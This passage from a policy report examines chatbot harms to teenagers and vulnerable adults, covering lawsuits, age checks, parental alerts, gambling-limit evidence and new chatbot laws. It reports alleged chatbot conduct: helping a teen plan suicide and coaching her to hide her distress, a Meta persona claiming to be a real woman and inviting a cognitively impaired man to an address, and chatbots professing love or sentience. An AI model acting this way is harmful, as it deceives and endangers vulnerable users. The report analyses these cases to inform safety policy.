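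Her parents allege that Gemini convinced her that she had several severe mental disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. They had not known that she could use it. The default setting made her less safe, because access to the chatbot was on from the start and nobody had asked her parents.

Emma also tried to stop, at one point asking how to end what she called her "addiction" to asking AI questions. This is a rare record of a teenager looking for the kind of limit a self-binding tool could provide.

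The warning that reached Emma's parents came from monitoring software used by her school. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) reports, from the complaint, that Emma started a document about her funeral on 13 February and that the software flagged it on 17 March, 32 days later. Because the school had set the software up wrongly, the alert went to a counsellor who had left nine months earlier, and the counsellor contacted the family. Neither Emma nor her parents had opted in to the monitoring, so the case supports automatic alerts. It also shows how easily an alert can fail to reach a family, since this one depended on a former employee who still read them.

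In Bloomberg's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026), Google spokesman José Castañeda said the company was reviewing the claims and that its AI search features direct people who may be in crisis to hotlines. His response does not address the family's complaint that Google never alerted an adult. A hotline notice leaves it to the child to seek help, and Emma was allegedly learning from the same chatbot how to keep adults from finding out.

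### What the courts have decided

The main ruling so far came in Garcia's case in May 2025. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected Character.AI's free speech argument, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. A judge deciding whether a case can continue assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling did not establish what the chatbot said to Sewell or how it affected him. According to Mondaq, a legal information site, the judge also left open whether the chatbot was a "product", and the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

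Court filings in January 2026 disclosed that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's suit and others from Colorado, Texas and New York. The filings did not give the terms. Settlements may help the families, but they leave the disputed facts undecided, including the ages the children had entered.

Character.AI's bankruptcy is another obstacle, because a filing normally pauses private lawsuits against the company. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The coalition reserved the right to object to a sale but did not formally oppose one.

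The Raine case is still at the pre-trial stage. *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (MLex, 2026) reports that a San Francisco judge agreed in early 2026 to coordinate it with 11 similar suits and paused them all until a trial judge took over. In July there were about two dozen suits, and the families' lawyers expected at least 50, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). Swift thought the litigation could last for years. By 1 December there were 33 suits, including the Habib family's, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026).

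Most of the people in the early ChatGPT suits were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the lawyers' summary of eight of the suits. Five concerned deaths. Two of the people who died, Adam Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, were minors, and a default assigned by age could have covered at most those two.

Emma's case has moved from a state court to a federal court in California, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

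### Missed minors and failed protections

Only the Texas girl's case clearly began with a failure to identify a child. She was using Character.AI at nine, although its terms excluded children her age. An age check would have had a fair chance of stopping her, but the errors in Australia's trial suggest it might have failed.

Character.AI admitted 13-year-olds and had no separate version for them, so Sewell and Juliana would have received the same product even if they had proved their ages. Adam was also old enough to use ChatGPT, which had no teen mode until 16 months after his death. Emma was using an account from her school. Google allegedly withholds from student account holders the full chat records that ordinary account holders can see. If so, Google could already tell that she was a student.

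In these four cases, the protection itself was allegedly missing or too weak. The Texas boy's case probably belongs with them because he was 15 and so also above the minimum age. Mathias's case is harder to classify without knowing what age ChatGPT had on record.

Much of this pattern reflects when the cases occurred, so the older cases are a poor guide to how much age checks matter today. When the adult and teenage versions were the same, a teenager who gave a false birth date lost little protection. That teenager loses more now that ChatGPT has a teen mode and Character.AI has closed open-ended chat to minors, so later cases may well involve more minors whom age checks failed to identify.

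### Which design might have changed the conversations

The entries in the table below are judgements, not findings, about whether a design would have changed the conversations if the family's allegations are accurate. They do not cover whether a child would have lived or avoided a crisis, because nobody can know that. "Exclusion" means a ban with a working age check.

| Child | Opt-in control | Age-assigned default | Universal default | Exclusion of minors |
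|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell | Possibly, because his parents were already worried | Probably, by blocking sexual roleplay | Possibly, through crisis referrals | Probably |
| Juliana | Unlikely, because her parents did not know | Possibly | Probably, through crisis referrals | Probably |
| Texas boy | Possibly, because his parents already set limits | Probably | Possibly | Probably |
| Texas girl | Unlikely | Unlikely with a false birth date | Probably, unless she turned it off | Probably |
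| Adam | Possibly, through an alert to a linked parent | Uncertain | Possibly, if it had held up in long chats | Probably, but he would also have lost a study aid |
| Mathias | Unlikely | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably |
| Emma | Unlikely for her parents, possibly for her school | Probably, if AI Mode had been off for pupils | Uncertain | Probably |

Adam's case is the strongest argument for a parental alert. If each of the 377 flagged messages had independently had only a 1% chance of triggering an alert, the chance of at least one alert would still have been about 98% (1 − 0.99³⁷⁷ ≈ 0.98). Real systems do not miss messages at random, and ChatGPT's current alerts performed much worse than that in Common Sense Media's tests. Even so, with so many flags, the main obstacle would probably have been account linking rather than detection. Adam and a parent would have had to link their accounts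 first, and few families do.

An age-assigned default looks more promising for Sewell, because the complaint is mainly about a sexual and romantic relationship, and protections for teenagers have prevented such relationships fairly well in tests. A universal filter would have protected him less if he could have switched it off.

Juliana's parents allege that she repeatedly mentioned suicide to a chatbot character and that its replies never included a crisis line. A service could refer users to one without knowing their age, so a 13-year-old, a 17-year-old with a false birth date and an adult would all get the same referral. Few adults would object to the referral, though they might object to a content filter.

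Mathias's conversations would be hard for all three kinds of safeguard to catch, because they may not have looked dangerous until late. His father, Charbel Habib, argues for excluding minors. In Tech Justice Law's announcement, he grants that AI will help cure cancer and raise productivity, but says that none of this happens in a chat with a 15-year-old.

The table includes only children whom a chatbot allegedly harmed, so excluding minors looks effective in every row. To judge exclusion fairly, one would also have to count the minors who would lose a study aid or a chatbot they confide in, and those who would move to a less careful service.

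Taking away a companion chatbot can itself be dangerous. In another suit against Character.AI, filed in September 2025, a New York family alleges that their daughter attempted suicide after her parents cut off her access to the app. One case cannot show how common this is or whether she would have attempted suicide anyway, but it suggests that a service closing its chats to minors should do so gradually, as Character.AI did, and direct them to other support.

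### What case reports can and cannot show

A single well-documented conversation can prove that a failure is possible. If a company claims that its chatbot always refers suicidal users to a crisis line, one authentic transcript of a suicidal user receiving no referral disproves the claim. Cases can also show how a failure happens, so that a company can test for it. The Raine complaint describes flags that did not lead to action. In Emma's case, the chatbot was available through a search page that her parents had no reason to think about. A tester who only opened new accounts and sent single prompts would have found neither problem.

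Court cases, including the 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, cannot show how often failures happen. The total number of conversations is unknown, and the number of suits depends on who saved the chats, who found a lawyer and which cases the lawyers thought they could win. Many families never learn what was on a child's phone, and others may find chats that had nothing to do with the child's death.

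Some teenagers who use chatbots would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. For illustration, if 10 million teenagers used chatbots and 6 in every 100,000 died by suicide each year, there would be 600 deaths a year among users. The total would be 660 if chatbots raised the risk by 10%, and 540 if they lowered it by 10%. In all three situations, hundreds of families could find recent conversations with a chatbot, some of them containing bad replies. Disturbing cases can therefore occur whether chatbots do harm overall, do good overall or make no difference.

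A product that saves lives on balance can still contribute to particular deaths, and a company that could easily have prevented those deaths should have done so. The figures show only that a product's overall effect can't be judged from a list of tragic cases.

Causation is hard to establish even in a single case, because a transcript does not show what the teenager would have done without the chatbot. The Raines point to months of increasingly dangerous conversations, while OpenAI points to risks that began years earlier. Both could be right, because a chatbot can worsen a crisis it did not start. The order of events helps a little. Emma's lawyers say she had no history of mental illness and that her crisis began in the month she started using AI Mode heavily. However, a teenager whose mood is already falling may turn to a chatbot before anyone notices the change.

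The lawsuits also leave out teenagers whom a chatbot helped, since someone it persuaded to talk to a school nurse has no reason to sue. The only record of such a conversation may be on the company's servers. A policy based only on litigation would not account for young people who lose a helpful app to an age restriction.

Legal complaints are one-sided by design. Lawyers select the worst passages from what may be thousands of pages of chat logs, and companies respond with passages that favour them. Outsiders could check both selections against a full transcript, but publishing one could expose a dead child's private thoughts and dangerous details. Courts could instead let independent clinicians review the complete records in confidence and report how often the chatbot responded well or badly.

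Government lawsuits may reveal more about rates. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight states filed against OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The states accuse OpenAI of giving false reassurance through measures including age ratings of 12+ and 13+, and of collecting children's data without taking proper steps to identify children. To test those claims, the states could demand OpenAI's counts of minors it failed to identify, parents with linked accounts, and flagged conversations. The states' case against Meta revealed the low uptake of Instagram's break reminder in the same way.

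## Adults whose vulnerability no age check reveals

No age check would have protected the adults in the early ChatGPT lawsuits. A 45-year-old can be suicidal, psychotic or in early dementia and still pass an age check. Only protections that they opt into, or that apply to every user, can help such adults.

### How many users show signs of distress

The largest public count is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The shares below are from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are based on an assumed 900 million weekly users, the total OpenAI gave in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

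| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Possible heavy emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

Some users belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The shares also include minors. But even if the roughly 100 million minors who use ChatGPT were three times as likely as adults to show signs of suicidal planning, about 980,000 of the 1.35 million users showing those signs would be adults.

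To get these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each problem, reviewed them with mental health experts and looked for conversations that matched. It warned that a system sensitive enough to find a useful share of the real cases will also raise false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of users were in crisis, and the system caught 90% of them but also flagged one in 2,000 other users. It would flag about 0.14% of all users, and more than a third of those flagged would not be in crisis. The count also misses people who hide their distress from the chatbot.

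A weekly share is a poor measure of how many people have a crisis over a year. The yearly share would be 0.15% if the same users showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and 7.8% if different users did each week. The true figure lies between the two, and an opt-in protection would have to reach all of these people before their crisis began.

OpenAI does not appear to have published newer shares, and its categories do not cover cognitive impairment.

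### Protections that adults can choose

ChatGPT's main opt-in protection for adults is Trusted Contact, which extends the idea of parental alerts to people over 18. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If the monitoring system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
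3. Trained reviewers assess the situation, with a target of under an hour.
4. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up, without a transcript.

The warning in step 2 respects the user's autonomy, but a user who wants no interference could respond by removing the contact, which OpenAI allows at any time.

OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. A producer working on NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) opened a new ChatGPT account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI says ChatGPT may recommend the feature to someone who types about suicidal thoughts, but by then the week a contact has to accept the invitation could be too long.

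Some people at risk want this kind of protection. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, held focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. Participants wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Many adults who confide in chatbots already know they are vulnerable. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people with mental health concerns who used AI for emotional support. Of these, 37% had had active suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication.

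However, people in treatment do not always tell anyone about a crisis. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. Her mother told NPR that Sophie's parents, best friend and therapist had not known how serious her condition was. Trusted Contact did not exist then, and it would have required her to name one of the people she was hiding her thoughts from. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others.

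Psychosis can make opting in even less likely. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm, of which 55% involved delusions. Loss of insight, meaning failure to recognise one's beliefs as symptoms, appeared in 60% of reports by others but only 22% of first-hand reports. That gap makes sense, since people who think they are well seldom report themselves as ill. They also have no reason to turn on a safeguard. Trusted Contact would not cover many of them anyway, because it responds to self-harm, not delusions.

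Adults can also use ordinary settings to protect themselves. They can turn off ChatGPT's memory so it carries less from one chat to the next, choose a less effusive personality or set a time limit on their phone. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people do this for their own safety.

### Protections that apply to everyone

ChatGPT gives all users crisis referrals, refuses to provide instructions for self-harm and suggests breaks during long sessions. It also sends sensitive conversations to a model that handles them more carefully, and the user may not notice the switch, according to heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*. In May 2026 OpenAI added "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time. They are meant to help it detect risks that become clear only over several chats.

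OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut replies that broke the company's rules by 65% in real conversations about suicide or severe mental illness, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. In difficult conversations, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

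If harm fell in proportion to bad replies, cutting those replies by 65% for every user would prevent 650 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges in the earlier model, compared with 16 for the opt-in tool. Nobody has shown that harm falls this way, but the difference is so large that the universal cut would still prevent more harm if these estimates were considerably wrong.

The evidence for safety summaries comes from OpenAI's internal tests. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that performance on suicide and self-harm improved by 39% when the signs of danger were spread over several conversations. It gives no starting rate, so safe replies could have risen from 20% to 28%, or from 70% to 97%. Other users seem to lose little, since testers had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries.

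Referring a user to a crisis line may not be enough. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to Rottenberg, but it is unclear whether she contacted it, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a person trained to assess the risk.

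A company could try to do this by alerting relatives or emergency services without the user's agreement. In the earlier false-alarm example, a service with 900 million users would wrongly flag about 450,000 people a week. Showing them a hotline number would take each of them a few seconds. Telling their families that they might be suicidal would be a serious breach of privacy, and could put someone with a violent partner in danger. It might also stop people who really were in crisis from confiding in the chatbot. Consent therefore matters much more for alerts than for referrals.

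Some protections now reserved for teenagers might suit adults too. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teen mode proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. This argument is weak for features such as violent fiction, which many adults want and use safely, but stronger for a chatbot's claims to have feelings. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of people who reported psychological harm, every participant's chatbot had professed romantic love or close friendship and misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Conversations with such statements were twice as long as those without them, though longer conversations also leave more room for them.

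### What happened with gambling limits

Online gambling is the closest comparison researchers have tested in practice, because adults who struggle to control their gambling can also choose to restrict themselves, but few do so unprompted. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* describes a study of almost 50,000 gamblers in which 1.31% chose a deposit limit, a cap on payments into their account. In Britain about one in five accounts has such a limit, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies behavioural science to policy. But more than a third of those limits are above £50,000.

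*Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) tested whether asking people to set a deposit limit would reduce how intensely they gambled. A gambling company based in Finland's Åland Islands randomly assigned new customers to see a prompt at one of three points or not at all. For 90 days, the researchers followed 4,328 customers who mainly played online slot machines.

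| When the prompt appeared | Set a limit | Limit-setters who later raised or removed it | Lost money overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.5% | 40.6% | 79.2% |
| At registration | 45.0% | 31.4% | 79.1% |
| Before the first deposit | 38.8% | 29.2% | 80.5% |
| After the first deposit | 21.9% | 39.0% | 77.5% |

The prompt at registration raised uptake sevenfold, but customers who saw a prompt lost about as much money as those who did not, even among the most active tenth of players. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the customers who most needed a limit declined to set one, set it too high or later raised it. More than a quarter of all customers never returned after their first day of gambling, so a limit could do little for them.

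Without the random assignment, the limits might have looked more effective. Heirene and Gainsbury (2021), in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, found that customers who set a limit then reduced their losses relative to those who did not. But people who set a limit may already have decided to gamble less.

The trial also provides some evidence that people who opt in know they are at risk, which would make low uptake matter less. Among customers who were not prompted, those who set a limit lost more than those who did not.

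Wilcox wants ChatGPT to offer Trusted Contact to all users before any emergency. The gambling results suggest that this could increase uptake severalfold. The benefit might also last longer than that of a deposit limit, because a contact who has accepted the invitation can receive an alert without further effort or self-control from the user.

Self-exclusion is a stronger form of self-binding. Britain's national scheme, GAMSTOP, lets people block themselves from all licensed gambling sites for at least six months, and they cannot cancel early. Chatbots have no equivalent, so an adult who wanted to stop using companion characters would have to close each account separately and could open another within minutes.

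Mandatory limits do not depend on anyone opting in, but their results have varied. In *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (2008), Broda, LaPlante and colleagues found that one betting company's cap on deposits affected only 160 of 47,000 customers, and that their gambling became slightly worse after they reached it. Norway's state gambling company introduced a monthly loss limit for all its customers. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* reports that four fifths of the 2,352 customers surveyed approved of the limit, and that very few of those who reached it went on to gamble elsewhere. Sweden imposed a weekly limit during the pandemic, but *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems* reports that many affected customers of one company went on to gamble with others. A chatbot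 company that imposed limits alone would face the same problem.

The comparison with gambling is weakest on the harm itself. A deposit limit directly prevents losses, and nobody urgently needs to gamble. A cap on chatbot use could cut someone off during a crisis, and a short conversation could do harm without reaching the cap. Gambling companies also usually know who their customers are, whereas people can use some chatbots without an account.

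### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, had cognitive problems after a stroke. Reuters reported in August 2025 that he had set out that March to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona created by Meta. He had received flirtatious messages from it on Facebook Messenger, including assurances that it was a real woman and an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train and died of his injuries three days later.

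An age check would have confirmed only that he was an adult. An opt-in tool would have required him to recognise the danger, which he did not, and an alert like Trusted Contact's would not have helped, because he was not talking about self-harm. The chat carried a notice that AI generated the messages, but this was of little use to a man with impaired judgement when the messages contradicted it.

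A rule that no chatbot may claim to be human or suggest meeting at a real address, for any user, could have prevented the invitation without Meta needing to know that he was vulnerable. Some adults would find their roleplay less immersive, but they could still flirt with a character and arrange meetings in an invented place. A ban on romantic characters would also have protected him, but it would restrict adults much more.

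### OpenAI's plan for an adult mode

OpenAI has also considered giving adults fewer protections. ChatGPT already had a mild default that adults could leave by asking. Altman wrote in September 2025 that it should not normally produce much flirtatious talk, but should if an adult requested it. A month later he announced that verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025).

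In January 2026 OpenAI's advisory council on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The advisers expected minors to get around the age check, and the 12% error rate in age prediction supported that concern. They also warned that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent. One adviser, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". A flawless age check would keep minors out but would not prevent dependence among adults, because a lonely or suicidal adult would pass it.

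OpenAI first planned to launch the mode in December 2025, then postponed it twice, the second time indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers had struggled to keep illegal scenarios out of the model's output and that some investors thought the profit would be too small to justify the risk. OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September 2026, the mode still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

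The case for letting most adults choose is strong. By OpenAI's estimates, more than 99% of users show none of the three signs of distress in a given week, and a company would need a good reason to deny all of them something legal because it might harm a few. But adults who choose an erotic mode might be lonelier than average, so a much larger share of them could be at risk. OpenAI could measure that share in a small trial before a general launch.

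OpenAI could keep some protections in an adult mode, such as crisis referrals and the refusal to give self-harm instructions, which have little to do with why people want erotica. It could also copy a rule from the Åland gambling company, which applied a lower deposit limit immediately but made customers wait seven days for a higher one. A similar wait before the adult mode started would stop someone from turning it on impulsively on a bad night, though it would do little about a dependence that grew over months.

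Keeping erotica out of ChatGPT restricts adults less than a legal ban would, because smaller companies already offer it. But it may not protect the adults OpenAI's advisers worry about, because some of those adults will use the smaller companies' services instead, where the safeguards for a user in crisis may be weaker.

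## What laws now require

Many of the safeguards described so far are company policies, which companies can weaken or withdraw. In 2027, California and New York will start requiring protections for minors and for adults whose age a company has not established.

### When the duties apply

Chatbot laws differ in what a company must know about a user before it has to protect them, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 19 may be protected under one law but not another.

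| When the duty applies | Examples | What the 15-year-old gets |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows that the user is a minor | The rules for minors in California's SB 243 | Nothing, unless the company learns their real age |
| The company has not established that the user is an adult | California's SB 1119 and New York's S9051B, both from 2027 | Protection, unless they pass an age check |
| Always | The rules for all users in SB 243 and in New York's 2025 companion law | Protection |

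A law that applies only when a company knows a user is a minor gives the company a reason not to ask users' ages. Companies' own policies also depend on this knowledge. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) points out that chatbot companies typically prohibit children from using their platforms, but must know a user's age before they can apply the rule. Companies have a strong reason to check ages when the law makes them restrict everyone unless they do.

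### California

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companion chatbots to refer any user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content, according to Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026), a law firm's guide.

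Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243, saying it might end up banning minors from using these chatbots. On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It replaces SB 243's three duties to known minors with a much longer list and keeps the rules that cover all users.

The bill text, published by CalMatters (2026), gives companies a choice. They can determine each user's age, mainly from a signal sent by the user's device or app store, or give every user the minors' protections. Four of those protections are default settings:

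- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones.
- Push notifications are off.
- A continuous session lasts no more than one hour.
- Total chat time is no more than two hours a day.

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. If 2% of teenagers had a linked parent, the other 98% would keep all four settings until they turned 18. But this rule also gives teenagers a reason to ask a parent to link accounts, so uptake could rise well above 2%, partly because families want to loosen the protections.

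Users aged 16 and 17 can return to stored conversations, and a company may provide them with memory by default if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening its safety measures.

The time limits should be more effective than TikTok's 60-minute prompt, because a teenager cannot dismiss them with a passcode. However, the daily limit covers only one company's chatbots, so a teenager who reaches it can switch to a competitor's. The text also has no exception for a teenager who reaches the limit while talking about suicide, so companies will have to plan how to end such a conversation safely.

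A company could avoid age checks by giving everyone the minors' protections, but few companies with general chatbots are likely to do so. The two-hour limit and the ban on simulated romance would apply to adults until the company had actual knowledge that they were adults. Companies whose customers use a chatbot all day at work will probably prefer to check ages. A company can also exclude minors, in which case it only has to determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so.

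SB 1119 applies to any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. Eichen and Leong expect this to include some general chatbots. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop such a chatbot from doing 14 things with minors, including claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support and helping them get around parental controls. Such a list will probably help less when users show indirect signs of suicide risk. In Mock and colleagues' tests, chatbots missed these signs as often with a protective prompt as without one.

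If a company determines that a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it must notify a linked parent or give the minor a direct way to reach a crisis line. It does not have to notify the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. A company could therefore give the simulated 14-year-old whose father is abusive a direct way to reach a crisis line without alerting the father.

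SB 1119 also prohibits companies from selling minors' personal information or using it for anything beyond a few purposes, such as providing the service and keeping users safe. The limit on use could end OpenAI's default of training on teenagers' chats, unless training counts as maintaining the service.

Independent auditors must check large companies' compliance by 1 January 2029, or before launch for later products, and then every two years. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, an exemption that probably covers most dedicated companion apps. The attorney general receives a summary of each audit and needs cause to request the full report, and the public gets only a high-level summary. An earlier draft would have required auditors to send their reports to the attorney general, who would have published an annual report on them.

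Known minors may have fewer protections in the first half of 2027. The duty to determine users' ages starts on 1 January 2027, but most of the new protections start on 1 July. The text gives no later date for repealing SB 243's rules for known minors, so those rules appear to end on 1 January, six months before their replacements begin. The crisis and disclosure rules for all users continue throughout.

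### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The bill, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), defines "covered AI companion" broadly enough to include nearly any chatbot built on generative AI. The main exceptions are internal business tools and chatbots that can discuss only a narrow subject, such as customer service. The law bars twelve kinds of feature, grouped here by purpose.

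| Purpose | Barred features |
|---|---|
| Seeming human | Suggesting that it is human, alive or has emotions; claiming a relationship with the user or authority over them; giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals; deceiving minors about being a machine; any other simulation of companionship that the attorney general adds by regulation |
| Keeping the user engaged | Flattery; unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions; using personal or health information from an earlier session or more than 12 hours before; putting engagement ahead of safety |
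| Dangerous content | Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help; sexually explicit content |

A company may offer these features only if it has used an accepted method to determine that the user is not a minor and does not know that the user is one. It can rely on a user's claim to be a minor, but not on a claim to be an adult. It must also offer more than one method, including at least one that does not use a government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company.

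ChatGPT's age prediction may not meet the legal requirements. It can take up to two weeks to classify an account, so a new account would have to start without the barred features. Until the attorney general's rules take effect, a method must also "reasonably guard against circumvention", but Common Sense Media's testers kept adult accounts after saying they were 13. If regulators rejected age prediction, OpenAI would have to ask many more adults for a selfie, an ID or other proof of age.

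Two of the bans could make it harder to protect teenagers in danger. OpenAI's safety summaries carry notes about earlier signs of danger into later chats, but New York bars the use of mental health information from a previous session for minors and users whose age hasn't been checked, and it states no exception for safety. California's definition of memory, by contrast, excludes information needed to keep a child safe. New York's ban on unprompted questions about emotions might also discourage companies from letting a chatbot ask whether a teenager is in immediate danger, though a company could argue that the question responds directly to what the teenager wrote.

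| | California's SB 1119 | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Can a parent loosen the rules? | Yes, for memory, notifications and time limits | No |
| Independent audits | Yes, for large companies | No |
| Who can sue under the law | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm or their parents | The attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty | $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one | $25,000 per violation |
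| Main start date | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

In both states, adults lose most of these protections once a company knows their age. For example, once Meta had checked Thongbue Wongbandue's age, S9051B would not have stopped its persona from telling him it was human. SB 243's disclosure rule covers adults, but a similar notice did not protect him.

New York's 2025 companion law remains in force and applies to users of all ages. It requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts in users' conversations, the public radio station WSHU (2025) reported. This rule and California's similar one are the only protections in these four laws that would reliably cover an adult in crisis.

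### Other states and countries

Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. The state's attorney general published draft regulations in August, and Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to satisfy both Colorado's and California's requirements. By July, 12 states had passed some kind of consumer chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse.

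Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to keep sexual content and material promoting self-harm from users under 18. Services that can produce such material must check users' ages. The codes are separate from Australia's minimum age for social media.

Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another, but a chatbot that does neither can fall outside most of its duties. The government said in February 2026 that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. This would protect adults as well as minors, but much of what harms vulnerable users, such as encouraging emotional dependence, is legal and so would not be covered.

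The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This rule has applied since February 2025 and is unusual in explicitly covering vulnerable adults. It does not require any particular default, and a regulator would have to show both the exploitation and the likely harm. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for using AI companions without parental consent.

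China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like chatbots in December 2025. Companies would have to switch suspected minors to a special mode and let them appeal. They would also need a guardian's consent before offering a minor emotional companionship. If a user of any age explicitly said they intended to kill themselves, a person would have to take over the conversation.

### Bills in Congress

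The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to tell users of every age that they are not human. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. The bill then awaited a vote by the full Senate, according to the law firm Covington (2026), and that vote does not appear to have taken place.

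The House passed a broader package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 in June. Its chatbot rule is much milder and requires only that chatbots disclose that they are AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee approved four competing child-safety bills, some of which cover chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports.

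Another Senate proposal, the CHATBOT Act, resembles California's law. Teenagers' accounts would stay at the most protective settings unless they were connected to a family account, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026). But minors would need a parent's verifiable consent to open any account. A teenager whose parent was absent or abusive could lose access altogether, while California's law would still allow them a restricted version.

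The SAFE KIDS Act would also set rules for parental controls, requiring companies to send notifications when key safety settings change or a child faces an imminent risk of serious harm, according to Senator Curtis's office (2026).

In mid-November, senators still hoped to attach a measure against child exploitation to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The measure would make it easier for victims to sue online platforms, but it is not a chatbot bill. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027.

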